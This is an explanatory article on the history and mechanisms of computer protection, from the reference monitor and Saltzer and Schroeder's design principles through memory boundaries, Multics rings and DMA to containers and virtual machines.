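# Computer security as a system property: memory protection, process isolation, permissions and roles, and the comparison with AI systems

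## From trusting programs to enforcing rules

Computer security concerns who may use or change a computer and the information stored in it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists three kinds of violation: someone without authority reads information, alters it, or prevents legitimate users from reaching it. Many defences are physical or organisational, such as locked doors and background checks on staff. The paper uses the term "protection" for the narrower subject of what a running program can do to stored information, including other people's. This subject developed in the 1960s, when several people first began to use one computer at the same time. Over roughly the next decade, researchers working largely for the US military shifted from trying to make programs behave to working out how to build machines on which a badly behaved program could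 do little harm to others.

### One job at a time, then many

Most early computers ran in batch mode. Users handed in their programs on punched cards or paper tape, operators ran the jobs one at a time, and users came back later for the output. A running job had no other program in memory to damage, and it had no other data to read if the operators had removed the previous customer's tapes from the drives. Security at a sensitive site therefore meant keeping people out of the computer room and shielding the equipment to contain its radio emissions. Weissman (1969) observed in *Security Controls in the ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* that this approach favoured running one job at a time.

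The separation was incomplete, because one program's output usually still sat on tape or disk when the next program ran, as *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of the military's part in computer security, points out. Hardly anyone worried about this, and operators who did could quickly and cheaply erase or remove sensitive material between jobs. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a report by a Defense Science Board task force, gives the ease of doing so as the reason the problem had not been urgent until then.

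Time-sharing removed the separation. A time-sharing system runs each job for a short interval, records where it stopped, and moves to the next, returning to each job so quickly that a person at a terminal rarely notices the gaps. By 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve up to 24 people at once this way, over teletypewriters connected through its telephone system. Time-sharing made economic sense because programmers could find and fix mistakes at the keyboard instead of waiting hours for a printout, and the expensive processor was idle less often. But several users' programs and data now shared main memory, and the users worked out of sight at terminals in other rooms or buildings.

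This section uses the later terms "process" and "kernel". A process is a running program together with its own memory and rights. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It shares out the machine among processes and runs with full control of the hardware. Writers in the 1960s used "monitor", "supervisor" and "executive" sometimes for the kernel and sometimes for the whole operating system.

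When two processes share memory, a wrong address in one can overwrite the other, so the designers of time-sharing systems had to divide memory and enforce the boundaries. MIT's designers did little more than that. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, MIT needed to stop one user's program from overwriting another's, but in practice few people minded whether users could read one another's data. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described with more concern how visible manual controls had given way to "logical and intangible program controls".

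### Hostile programs

The armed services could not take the universities' view. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, a paper for the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City, Ware (1967) noted that the military called the problem computer security, while civilians called it computer privacy. Willis Ware worked at the Rand Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government. After his talk he handed over to Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified communications and decodes other countries'.

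Peters told the conference that programs on a shared military machine "must be considered to be hostile". He concluded that the hardware had to detect and stop any attempt by a program to read or write memory outside its assigned area. Several products on the market blocked stray writes but allowed stray reads. Peters said that protection against reading was just as important where classified material was involved.

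It makes sense that those products checked writes but not reads if their makers had only faults in mind. A faulty program that writes outside its area destroys somebody's work, and the victim complains, while one that reads outside its area picks up a meaningless number and usually harms only itself. Checking reads becomes necessary when a program may be deliberately written to read another user's data.

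Peters said little about how to build such a system, but three of his remarks anticipated the next decade's work. The monitor had to guard against users and operators alike. Somebody in authority had to approve it, so its designers had to be able to show that it worked, though Peters questioned whether anyone could tell who was in charge in a university. And the code with unrestricted access to memory should consist of a few well-tested units, since nobody can demonstrate much about a large program. He expected a properly designed monitor to cost perhaps 10 per cent more than a minimal one, an estimate that MacKenzie and Pottinger call optimistic.

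A system can protect well against accidents and badly against an adversary. Anderson found that the commercial systems of 1972 gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. Their designers had considered only a benign environment. If security officers' informal remarks were right, shared computers accidentally disclosed classified information less often than offices that handled it on paper. But a low rate of accidental disclosure is poor evidence of how well a system resists attack. A check that misses one random error in a million works very well against accidents, but an adversary searches for the case it misses and then uses that case every time.

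A large contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy for this. This led it to set up a task force in October 1967, chaired by Ware, whose report the Defense Science Board published in 1970. The report was classified Confidential until October 1975, and Ware recalled in a later reissue that industry at large had generally had no access to it.

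The first of the task force's seven conclusions was that providing satisfactory security is "in itself a system design problem". Security requires a combination of hardware, software, communications, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards, and the members added that software safeguards alone are not enough. Even a perfect operating system would not stop several of the vulnerabilities they catalogued. A transient hardware fault can switch off the circuit that checks memory bounds. A maintenance engineer can rewire a machine so that it seems to work normally while bypassing its protection. A programmer can leave a trap door, a hidden entry point that skips the controls, and an outsider can tap the telephone line to a terminal.

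The Defense Science Board's task force warned that operating systems were so large and complex that nobody could test them for every set of conditions that might arise. It thought existing technology could secure a closed installation, where every user held a clearance and every terminal and line had physical protection, but not an open one. Defense Department directives at the time prohibited shared systems outright, and the task force asked for a change so that contractors and military centres could gain experience with them.

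### Application-level trust and enforced properties

Application-level trust means relying on a program to follow the rules, with nothing outside it to stop a violation. An enforced system property is a guarantee that holds whatever a given program does, because something outside the program enforces it.

Suppose that Ann and Ben share a computer, and Ann tries to open Ben's salary file in a text editor. On a machine without protection, the editor's programmer may have added a check that refuses to open a file unless the person at the keyboard owns it. On a machine with protection, the editor doesn't need that check because it has to open the file through the kernel. The kernel identifies the process as Ann's, looks up who may read the file, and refuses the request. Ann sees the same message either way, so she can't tell from ordinary use which kind of machine she has.

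The two machines behave differently when the editor is faulty or replaced. Its author may have made a mistake that causes the comparison to fail for certain file names. Ann may write ten lines of her own that open files without any comparison. Somebody may give her a doctored copy of the editor that fetches Ben's salary file while she types. Each of these programs can read the file on the unprotected machine but not on the protected one, where the refusal doesn't depend on the editor.

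This "cannot" holds only under certain conditions. The editor must be unable to bypass the kernel, for instance by sending commands straight to the disk. Hardware usually prevents this with a single bit in the processor, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the privileged state bit. The bit is on only while the supervisor runs, and the sensitive instructions do not work without it. The kernel must also correctly identify Ann as the user, and its code and record of permissions must be correct and protected from the editor. So the protected machine also depends on trust, but in a few components that somebody can examine in advance, whereas the unprotected machine depends on the good behaviour of every program that anybody will ever run on it.

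The doctored editor cannot touch Ben's file, but it can read, copy and delete everything of Ann's, because the rule in force is that any program Ann runs may do whatever Ann may do. A policy sets out who may do what, and a mechanism is the hardware or software that enforces it. In this case the mechanism works, but the policy allows the harm. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline policy under which a reservations agent may book or cancel a seat for a passenger whose name he can supply, but may not print the passenger list, because the airline wants any police request for the list to reach the right level of management. This policy does not depend on computers, since the airline could rely on a contract or on the agent not knowing how to print the list. If the airline wants the computer to enforce the policy, it also needs a mechanism.

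Anderson wrote policies down precisely using a table borrowed from the computer scientists Graham and Denning. Each row stands for a subject, an active party such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object, something a subject acts on, such as a file, a device or a region of memory. The cell where they meet lists what the subject may do to the object, such as read, write or execute it. For example, Ann's row has "read, write" under her own files and an empty cell under Ben's salaries. A program can have both a row and a column, since it acts on files and other programs may start, stop or delete it.

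The table has to be able to change, which complicates even simple questions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a certain O'Hara could read file X. An empty cell does not rule this out, because O'Hara may have the right to fill it in, or to decide who may fill it in, and so on.

### Why patching kept failing

Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division thought that Ware's task force had described the problem but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned a study from the consultant James P. Anderson, who worked with a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government and delivered the result that October. The Air Force wanted computers that people with different clearances could share, but it could not safely run any, and the panel estimated that this wasted $100 million a year.

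The usual way to improve a system's security was what Schell called "penetrate and patch". A "tiger team" of experts tried to break in, the owners repaired the holes it had used, and another team tried again. When the panel reported, no known tiger team had ever failed, even against systems modified for security. Schell had seen people spend millions of dollars trying to make a system secure, with no real success.

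A team that tests a system by attacking it can prove that a flaw exists. If the attack fails, that proves very little, because the result depends on the team's skill and experience. As Anderson put it, the security state of the system is then simply unknown. Repairing every flaw the team found gives no assurance about the flaws it missed, and the manufacturer's next update may introduce new ones.

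The rest of the trouble came from how the machines worked. Most had two states. In user state, the hardware checked each memory reference against the limits set for the running program. In supervisor state, it made no meaningful checks. To read a disk, a program had to call the operating system, which did the job in supervisor state with unrestricted access. In most systems, the service routine could not identify its caller or check whether the caller had the right to make the request. An error in any such routine could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code ran in supervisor state, where defenders had to get all of it right. Patching one mistake left an attacker's odds roughly unchanged. In the panel's words, patches "tend to obscure penetration routes" and do little about the underlying problem.

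The tiger teams' perfect record is strong evidence about the systems they attacked, which were large and whose designers had not planned for an enemy. It does not show that testing and repair could never succeed on something much smaller, which is what the panel proposed to build.

### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The proposal rests on an abstract idea, the reference monitor, which checks each access by a subject to an object against the table of what the policy allows. Anderson traced the idea to earlier work by Butler Lampson and by Graham and Denning; MacKenzie and Pottinger credit Schell with the formulation that the panel adopted. The hardware and software that implement it must meet three requirements.

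The checker must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter it can make it approve anything. It must also always be invoked. If the system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards as the checker. Finally, the checker must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because without a full analysis nobody knows whether it resists tampering or can be bypassed.

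Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register that confined a user's program to its own memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state with bounds checking off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III was counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The panel thought the number of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system was not tamperproof, and added that every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

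The practical answer was the security kernel, which the panel defined as the software part of the reference monitor and its access controls. Designers had been adding security features to finished operating systems. Under the new approach, they would first put everything that mattered to security into a small program running directly on the hardware, then build the rest of the operating system on top of it. Errors in the rest of the system could cause crashes and inconvenience but would not break the security policy. An ordinary kernel is not necessarily a security kernel, since GCOS III had full control of its machine and still failed all three tests.

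Within a few years, the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, demonstrated the idea by writing a security kernel for a PDP-11/45 minicomputer in about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, although later kernels were much more complex. A small kernel also needs fewer programmers, which makes it easier to keep a hostile one from inserting a trap door. In a later project for its VAX computers, Digital Equipment Corporation guarded against such tampering by keeping the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network.

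The panel recommended building its own prototype on Multics, a time-sharing system that already kept programs in graded rings of privilege. The Department of Defense later turned such demands into formal evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, which reached its final form in 1983.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy, and it usually includes more than the security kernel. A program that manages a shared printer, for example, handles documents of every classification and has to send each to the right queue, so the ordinary rules against mixing levels would stop it from working. The designers have to exempt it from those rules, and an error in it can then leak a secret just as an error in the kernel can. Backup programs and network interfaces raise the same problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger call such programs trusted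 subjects and count them in the base. Anderson extended the concern to the compilers that translate the kernel's source code, and wanted either proof that they contained no trap doors or an independent check of their output.

The reference monitor is designed on the assumption that the system has correctly identified its users, so a thief with Ann's password gets the access listed in Ann's row of the table. The design also assumes that guards and locks protect the equipment, that communications are secure, and that the hardware works as its makers intended.

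### Eight design principles

By 1975 no one had used the idea of a security kernel to build a general-purpose system that they could show to be free of flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no complete method for building such a system existed. They instead offered eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, drawn from experience.

- *Economy of mechanism.* Keep the design small and simple, because an unwanted way in does not show up in normal use and people have to find it by reading the code line by line. A supervisor that protects itself with the same hardware that separates its users gives them one mechanism to inspect instead of two.
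- *Fail-safe defaults.* Refuse access unless a rule grants it. If a clerk leaves a name off a list of permitted users, that person complains the same day, whereas a name missing from a list of banned users may go unnoticed for years. The everyday case in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* is a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in.
- *Complete mediation.* Check every access to every object. A system that saves time by remembering yesterday's answer has to forget it when the owner withdraws permission, or a dismissed employee keeps reading the file.
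- *Open design.* Assume that attackers know how the mechanism works, and keep secret only the keys or passwords. A manufacturer that ships a system to thousands of customers cannot hide its workings anyway.
- *Separation of privilege.* Where possible require two keys held by different people, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes and as the military does for firing a nuclear weapon.
- *Least privilege.* Give each program and user only the rights that the task needs. A program that prints one report should be able to read that report and nothing else, so that an error in it spoils little and an investigator has few suspects.
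- *Least common mechanism.* Share as little machinery as possible between users. If a new function can go into a library that each user runs separately, it should not go into the supervisor, where a mistake would affect everybody.
- *Psychological acceptability.* Make the controls match the way people think about what they are protecting. A user whose intention is "only my two colleagues may see this" will make errors if he has to express it in some quite different notation.

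The paper presents these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. The principles can also conflict with each other. Complete mediation adds time to every access, and a very fine division of privileges gives users more settings to understand and get wrong.

Saltzer and Schroeder were more doubtful about an idea from physical security, comparing the effort needed to break a mechanism with the attacker's resources. This works for passwords. Four letters allow 456,976 combinations, which would take a person a long time to type at a terminal but would take a computer trying a million a second less than half a second. MacKenzie's university, Edinburgh, was still using four-letter passwords in the late 1980s. For a memory boundary or a permission check, the effort often can't be calculated. Systematic guessing may be logically incapable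 of defeating it, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and nobody can reliably say how long either will take.

In 1975, many of the most widely used commercial batch systems, including IBM's Disk Operating System for the System/370, had no way to stop a determined user from accessing any information they stored.

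## Memory boundaries between programs

The other protections in a computer depend on the boundaries in its memory. While the machine runs, the kernel keeps its record of who may read Ben's salary file in memory, along with the code that uses it to check access. If Ann's editor could write to those locations, it could add her name to the record or erase the check. In the 1960s designers built several kinds of hardware to prevent this. The designs differ in how small a piece of memory they can protect, and in how well they let programs share some memory while keeping the rest private.

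### Base and bounds

The simplest design keeps two numbers in a special processor register. The base is the address where the running program's memory begins, and the bound is the number of locations it may use. Suppose the kernel gives Ann's program 10,000 locations starting at 40,000 and puts Ben's program directly above it, at 50,000. While Ann's program runs, the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000. On most such machines, a program numbers its locations from zero and the hardware adds the base to each one.

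When Ann's program tries to read location 2,500, the hardware checks that 2,500 is below the bound, adds the base and fetches physical location 42,500. If the program tries to read location 12,000, either by mistake or because Ann wants to see Ben's data, adding the base would give 52,000, which belongs to Ben. But 12,000 is not below the bound, so the hardware blocks the access. The program cannot reach below 40,000 either, because it has no negative addresses.

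The failed comparison causes a fault. The processor abandons the instruction, records where the program stopped, and starts running the kernel at a fixed location. The kernel usually ends the program and reports an error. The hardware makes the same comparison when it fetches instructions, so Ann's program cannot jump into Ben's code. Before running Ben's program, the kernel loads his base and bound in place of Ann's.

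This keeps the two programs apart but does little else. Each program has one unbroken stretch of memory and may do anything within it, including overwriting its own instructions. If Ann and Ben both use the same library of routines, each needs a separate copy. A program that outgrows its stretch has to wait while the kernel moves it or its neighbour.

### Privileged mode and the way into the kernel

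The scheme fails if Ann's program can load the register, because the program could then set the base to zero and the bound to the size of the whole memory. The instruction that loads the register therefore works only while the privileged state bit is on, and that bit is on only in the kernel.

Ann's program still has to call the kernel, for instance to read from a disk, so something must turn the bit on. The hardware provides a single instruction that turns the bit on and jumps to an entry point the kernel set in advance. An instruction that only turned the bit on would give no protection, because the program could run its own next instruction in privileged mode. Letting the program choose the address would be little better, because Ann could jump just past the lines that check whether she may read the file.

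IBM's System/360, announced in April 1964, shows how this works in practice. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction and the privileged-state bit together in a "program status word". The SUPERVISOR CALL instruction stores the current word at one fixed place in memory and loads a new one from another, so the address and the bit change at the same time. An eight-bit code in the instruction tells the kernel which service the program wants. The new word is stored in ordinary memory, so the kernel has to protect that location too, or a program could substitute its own entry point.

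*Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) lists what a machine needs to supervise itself without an operator, including tamper-proof storage protection, a protected supervisor program, supervisor control of all input and output, a timer, and the absence of any instruction that halts the machine. Memory boundaries don't stop a program from holding the processor indefinitely, so a timer is needed to interrupt the program and return control to the kernel.

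### Storage keys on System/360

A System/360 program could form any address in memory, so IBM attached the protection to the memory itself. The hardware divided main storage into blocks of 2,048 bytes and held a five-bit key for each. Four of the bits encoded a number from 0 to 15, and the program status word held a number for the running program. When the program tried to write to a block, the hardware allowed it only if the two numbers were equal or the program's number was zero.

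If Ann's program has key 3 and Ben's has key 4, and Ann's program tries to write to one of Ben's blocks, the hardware leaves the block unchanged and interrupts Ann's program. Unlike a program under base and bounds, Ann's can occupy blocks scattered through memory.

The fifth bit determined whether the hardware also checked reads. IBM sold write protection and read protection as separate features, so a customer could install the first without the second. On such a machine, Ann could not damage Ben's data but could copy all of it. Peters of the NSA complained about this gap in 1967. The Model 67, which IBM designed for time-sharing, also protected against unauthorised reading.

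Four bits can keep only 15 programs apart, besides whatever runs with the master key. Sharing is also clumsy. To let Ann's program read one of Ben's blocks but not write to it, the kernel has to switch off the read check on that block, and then every other program can read it too.

IBM mainframes still use storage keys, mostly to protect parts of the system from one another. According to IBM's *Storage protection*, key 0 belongs to the supervisor, key 1 to the job scheduler and some related components, and key 7 to two database products. Nearly all ordinary programs share keys 8 and 9, so the system relies on address translation to separate them.

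### Descriptors on the Burroughs B5000

The Burroughs Corporation had introduced a finer kind of boundary in 1961. On its B5000, a program consisted of many segments, each a block of memory holding one logical unit such as a procedure or an array. A descriptor for each segment recorded its address and length. The program's descriptors were stored in a table of up to 1,024 words, and *Early Descriptor Architectures* explains that every memory reference went through this table. A program could therefore reach only the segments its table described.

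Suppose Ben's program keeps 100 salaries in an array, numbered 0 to 99, and mistakenly tries to read number 100. Under base and bounds, the hardware would return whatever the program had stored next to the array, because that location also belongs to Ben. The B5000 compared the number with the length in the descriptor and blocked the access. Its hardware thus caught errors within a program as well as attempts to access another program's memory, an idea that the CHERI processor designs revived decades later. The stored length provided this protection only because the hardware checked it. The Rice University Computer, from the same period, also stored a length for each array but left the checking to software.

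On the B5000, only a tag within the word distinguished a descriptor from any other word in memory, so a program able to write arbitrary words could presumably have forged a descriptor for someone else's memory. Burroughs gave users no assembly language, so their programs came from its ALGOL and COBOL compilers, which did not generate such code and were therefore part of the trusted computing base. In the later B6000, Burroughs moved the tag to a field outside the data word, according to *The Architecture of the Burroughs B5000*, published by the engineering museum SMECC.

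### Paging on Atlas

Paging began as a convenience for programmers. The Atlas computer, which the University of Manchester and its industrial partners completed in December 1962, had a small, fast core memory and a larger, slower magnetic drum. On earlier machines, programmers had to write the transfers between fast and slow memory themselves, which took vast amounts of their time, according to *Atlas Computer and the Invention of Virtual Memory, 1957-1962* on the engineering history site ETHW. *One-level storage system*, by Kilburn, Edwards and colleagues, describes how Atlas made the transfers automatically, so that a user could treat core and drum as a single store.

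To do this, the hardware translates addresses. It divides memory into pages of equal size and looks up where each page currently is. Suppose each page holds 1,000 locations. When Ann's program reads location 3,250, the hardware splits the address into page 3 and position 250. Page 3 is in physical memory block 57, which starts at location 57,000, so the hardware fetches location 57,250. If page 3 is on the drum instead, the lookup causes a fault, and the kernel brings the page into memory and restarts the instruction.

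Address translation protects programs from each other if each has its own table. Ben's program can also ask for location 3,250, but his table maps it to 12,250. As long as nothing in Ann's table maps to the block containing 12,250, her program can't reach that block with any address. The kernel has to prevent programs from accessing the tables and the register that selects the current one.

Atlas separated programs more crudely, using a "lock-out digit" in each page register that could bar user programs from the page. According to *Page Address Registers*, an account of this hardware, the supervisor set the digits for all of a program's pages whenever it suspended that program. If the supervisor had missed one, the next program could have accessed that page. *Virtual Memory* explains a later method, in which the processor held the current process's number and attached it to every address,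 so that an address matched only that process's own pages.

Paging divides memory into pages of equal size, which makes it easy for the kernel to find room, but the pages do not correspond to anything in the program. An array may end in the middle of a page, and the hardware does not stop the program from running past the end of the array into the rest of the page. *Early Descriptor Architectures* adds that early paging made it hard to protect instructions and data separately. Later processors store permissions with each page, including one that forbids running the page's contents as instructions.

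### Segments and rings on Multics

Multics combined segments with address translation and permissions. MIT built the system with General Electric, whose computer business Honeywell later took over, and, until 1969, with Bell Laboratories. It first ran on the GE-645. Schroeder and Saltzer's 1972 paper, *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, describes how Multics protected memory and proposes improvements to that protection.

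An address in Multics had two parts, a segment number and a position in the segment. For each process, the kernel kept a table of segment descriptors, each containing the segment's location and three flags, for reading, writing and executing. The kernel set these flags from a list of permitted users kept with the segment. Ann's process could therefore have read-only access to a segment while Ben's process could both read and write it. Storage keys could provide this combination only by letting every other program read the memory too. Checking the flags added little work, since the processor had to fetch the descriptor anyway to find the segment.

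However, the flags apply to a whole process, and programs within one process sometimes need different rights. Suppose Ben will let Ann look up individual salaries only through his program, which records each request. That program runs in Ann's process and must be able to read the salaries, but the rest of her process must not be able to.

Multics solved this with rings, numbered 0 to 7. A program in ring 0 had the most rights, and each ring outward had the same rights as the one inside it or fewer. The innermost parts of the kernel ran in ring 0, accounting and similar services in ring 1, and ordinary user programs in ring 4. Rings 2 and 3 were for protected programs that users wrote, like Ben's. A user could run an untested or borrowed program in ring 5, where it could not damage anything that only rings 0 to 4 could reach.

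Under the new design, each segment descriptor contained three ring numbers, R1, R2 and R3, in ascending order. These numbers determined which rings could use the segment, provided the matching flag was also on. For Ben's two segments, the numbers might be as follows.

| Action | Rings allowed | Salary data (3, 3, 3) | Lookup program (3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0 to R1 | 0 to 3 | none (flag off) |
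| Read | 0 to R2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Execute | R1 to R2 | none (flag off) | 3 |
| Call from outside, through a gate | above R2, up to R3 | none | 4 |

If Ann's program, in ring 4, tries to read the salary data directly, the processor blocks it because only programs in ring 3 or below may read that data. To call the lookup program, Ann's program makes a list of the addresses of its arguments, which are the name to look up and the place to put the answer. It then executes a CALL instruction. The processor checks that ring 4 may call this segment from outside and that the call is aimed at a gate, one of the permitted entry points at the start of the segment. If Ann's program aims at a location further in, past the instructions that record her request, the call fails.

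If the call passes, the processor changes the current ring to 3. It also uses the ring number to find the segment that holds the stack, the working area for local variables and return addresses. If Ann's program supplied the stack, it could choose one it could tamper with. The lookup program then starts at its gate, records the request and reads the salary.

Ann can also supply an address inside the salary data as the place for the lookup program to write its answer. Her own program can't write there, but the lookup program can, so it would overwrite a salary on her behalf. The lookup program could prevent this by checking each address itself, but every protected program would then have to do so correctly every time.

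Schroeder and Saltzer moved the check into the processor. Every pointer carries a ring number, and when a program follows a pointer the processor judges the access by the highest of these numbers:

- the ring in which the program is running
- the ring number in the pointer register
- the ring number in any stored address that the processor reads along the way
- the highest ring that could have written to the segment holding that stored address

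In Ann's case, the lookup program is in ring 3 but the pointer to her list carries a 4, so the processor treats the write as if ring 4 had made it and refuses it. Ann can't get around this by putting a zero in the stored address, because the list is in a segment that ring 4 can write to, and the last rule raises the number back to 4. The return instruction also relies on these pointer numbers, so it can't return control to Ann's program in a ring lower than 4. The lookup program could still defeat the check by deliberately lowering a pointer's number, but an ordinary oversight would not.

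Calls from an inner ring to an outer one were harder, because the called program might not have permission to read its arguments, and the return would need a temporary gate. The hardware passed these calls to the kernel.

### From the 645 to the 6180

The GE-645 had the flags but did not support rings in hardware. Its processor had only the usual two modes, so Multics kept a separate segment table for each ring, and every call between rings trapped into the kernel. These calls were slow, so programmers avoided them. Multics at first used just two rings for the supervisor and one for users, and for a time merged the two supervisor rings. The slow crossings also led programmers to put more code than necessary in ring 0, the innermost ring. The whole package that handled typewriter terminals ran there, although only copying data through shared buffers and starting the device needed protection.

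In 1972 and 1973 Roger Schell and Paul Karger evaluated the security of Multics on the 645, and the holes they found support the case for checking in hardware. UC Riverside's *Multics* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes one of them. To save time, the developers had moved a privileged routine into the caller's ring so that frequent operations would not need a ring crossing, but the routine relied on a register that the user's program could change. The processor also had a flaw. When one address led to another, it sometimes checked only the first, so a program could reach a segment without having its rights checked.

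The evaluators also found a disused supervisor entry point that handled its arguments incorrectly. They used it to make the supervisor alter its own code, and obtained a copy of MIT's password file. At a meeting, they handed one of the Multics developers a slip of paper with his password on it.

Schroeder and Saltzer presented their design in October 1971, and Honeywell built it into the 645's successor, the 6180, which was running Multics by 1973. On the 6180, a call into an inner ring used the same instructions as any other call and needed no trap, and the processor checked the arguments automatically. These changes removed a common source of mistakes and the main reason for taking shortcuts. They did not protect against other errors in ring 0, where a faulty program still had full access rights.

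### Why two levels won

Intel's x86 processors, which most personal computers use, offer four rings. Windows and Linux run the kernel in ring 0 and applications in ring 3, and do not use the other two. OS/2 used three rings, and some virtual machine software once ran guest operating systems in ring 1, but these were exceptions. Intel later proposed removing rings 1 and 2, but has since cancelled the proposal.

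Part of the reason is portability. Early versions of Windows NT also ran on processors with only two privilege levels, and an operating system that needs four cannot run on them. x86 paging also does little to separate the four rings, because each page has a single bit that controls which rings can access it. The hardware treats rings 0, 1 and 2 as supervisor, so a device driver in ring 1 can write to the kernel's pages unless the system also sets up segments to prevent it.

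Rings also fit only some problems. They protect Ben's lookup program from Ann but don't protect her from the program, because ring 3 can read everything in her process that ring 4 can. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings could not protect two programs from each other within one process. They accepted this because the strict order made the hardware cheap and the system easier to understand. The British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes later concluded that rings gave little or no improvement over two modes.

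Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, argues that two modes and paging are sufficient. Instead of many small segments in one process, a designer can use many small processes that each have their own page table and communicate through the kernel. This can protect Ann's and Ben's programs from each other. Shapiro cites KeyKOS and his own research system, EROS, as examples. But most people use Unix or Windows, and he concedes that neither preserved the main security foundations of Multics. In both, much code shares ring 0, and an error in any of it can expose all of memory.

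Shapiro attributes the fate of the Multics hardware to economics. By 1973, when Honeywell was selling Multics commercially, cheaper machines were spreading and the industry was settling on simpler features. Multics could not move to those machines because they lacked the segments and rings it depended on.

### Devices that bypass the processor

All these checks apply when the processor's instructions access memory. Disk controllers and network cards often use direct memory access instead. The kernel gives the device an address and a count, and the device copies the data itself while the processor does other work. The running program's bounds or page table do not apply to the device, so if it has the wrong address, it can overwrite Ben's data even when the registers restrict Ann's program to her own memory.

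At a minimum, a system should let only the kernel start a device. System/360 did this by making all input and output instructions invalid for ordinary programs. The kernel then has to check each request in software. If Ann's program has a bound of 10,000 and asks for a disk block to be read into its location 12,000, the kernel must compare the location with the bound, as the hardware would if the program tried to write there itself. Otherwise the disk will write to memory outside the program's bound.

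System/360 added a second barrier by attaching a storage key to each device operation. If the kernel started a transfer for Ann with key 3, the hardware stopped it at the first attempt to write to a block with Ben's key. The key mattered because devices reached memory through channels, which ran short programs and fetched the commands from main memory as they went. If the kernel had checked the commands but left them where Ann's program could write to them, she could have changed the address after the check. Atlas's lock-out digit dealt with the opposite danger by keeping programs away from a page while a device was using it.

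For decades personal computers had no equivalent of the channel's key. On a machine without one, moving a device driver out of the kernel into its own process achieves less than Shapiro's argument suggests, because the driver can still direct the device to overwrite the kernel's memory. With FireWire and Thunderbolt ports, equipment plugged in by a stranger could do the same.

Many current machines have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which gives each device its own page table. The kernel enters only the pages that a transfer needs, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. Because it controls access by whole pages, a device that may write to a small buffer can also write to anything else on the same page. The kernel also has to withdraw permission when the transfer ends. This takes time because the IOMMU keeps copies of recent table entries, which must be cleared too, and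 some systems delay clearing them to improve performance. Until the copies are cleared, the device can still write to memory that the kernel may already have given to another program.

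## Process isolation and its return on each new platform

Process isolation means separate memory plus control of every other channel between processes. With separate memory alone, Ann's program can't read the salaries from the memory of Ben's program, but it may be able to read the file he saved them in, send his program a signal that kills it, or connect to it over the network. The kernel controls these channels by denying processes direct access to them, so a process has to go through the kernel each time it uses one.

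Isolating a process requires controlling many channels. *Capsicum*, a 2010 paper by Watson, Anderson and colleagues on restricting programs under FreeBSD, a version of Unix, lists eleven sets of names that all processes on a machine share. These include file paths, network addresses, shared memory, the system clocks, and the process numbers that one program uses to signal or debug another. If a designer overlooks one of these sets, a program may be able to reach other programs through it.

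### One request to the kernel

A process makes a request to the operating system through a system call, such as SUPERVISOR CALL on System/360. On a modern Linux machine, for example, Ann's editor would use a system call to try to open Ben's salary file.

1. The editor puts the number of the "open" call in one register and the address of the file's name in another, then executes the system call instruction.
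2. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to the kernel's entry point.
3. The kernel uses the call number to find the right routine. It copies the file's name into its own memory, because otherwise another part of the editor could change the name after the kernel had checked it.
4. The routine follows the path one directory at a time. At each directory, and then at the file, it compares the process's user ID, which is Ann's, with the stored permissions.
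5. The permissions don't let Ann read the file. The kernel puts an error code in a register, leaves privileged mode and resumes the editor.

If the file had been Ann's, the kernel would have recorded it in a table of the process's open files and returned its position in that table, a small number called a file descriptor. The editor supplies this number with each later read. The kernel then checks that the process opened the file for reading, but it doesn't recheck the file's permissions. If Ben lets Ann read a file and later withdraws that permission, an editor that already has the file open can keep reading it, which falls short of complete mediation.

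### Containers, virtual machines and sandboxes

All the processes on a machine normally share one kernel, so a flaw in any of its several hundred system calls can expose them all. Containers and virtual machines differ in how much of the system they share, and so in how far an attacker can get with such a flaw.

A container is a group of processes with a private view of the system. The kernel gives the group its own file tree, process numbers and network addresses, so a program in one container normally cannot even name a file in another. The containers still share the kernel, and a kernel flaw can expose all of them. Docker, a widely used container system, reduces the risk by blocking around 44 of more than 300 system calls by default. Its documentation calls this moderately protective, since a stricter list would break more applications.

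A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among the virtual machines. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one machine's kernel gains control of that machine but needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach its neighbours. The extra kernels take up memory, and lecture notes from the University of Washington describe virtual machines as offering good isolation but making it hard to share. Two processes can open the same file, while two virtual machines need a network connection or a specially arranged shared folder.

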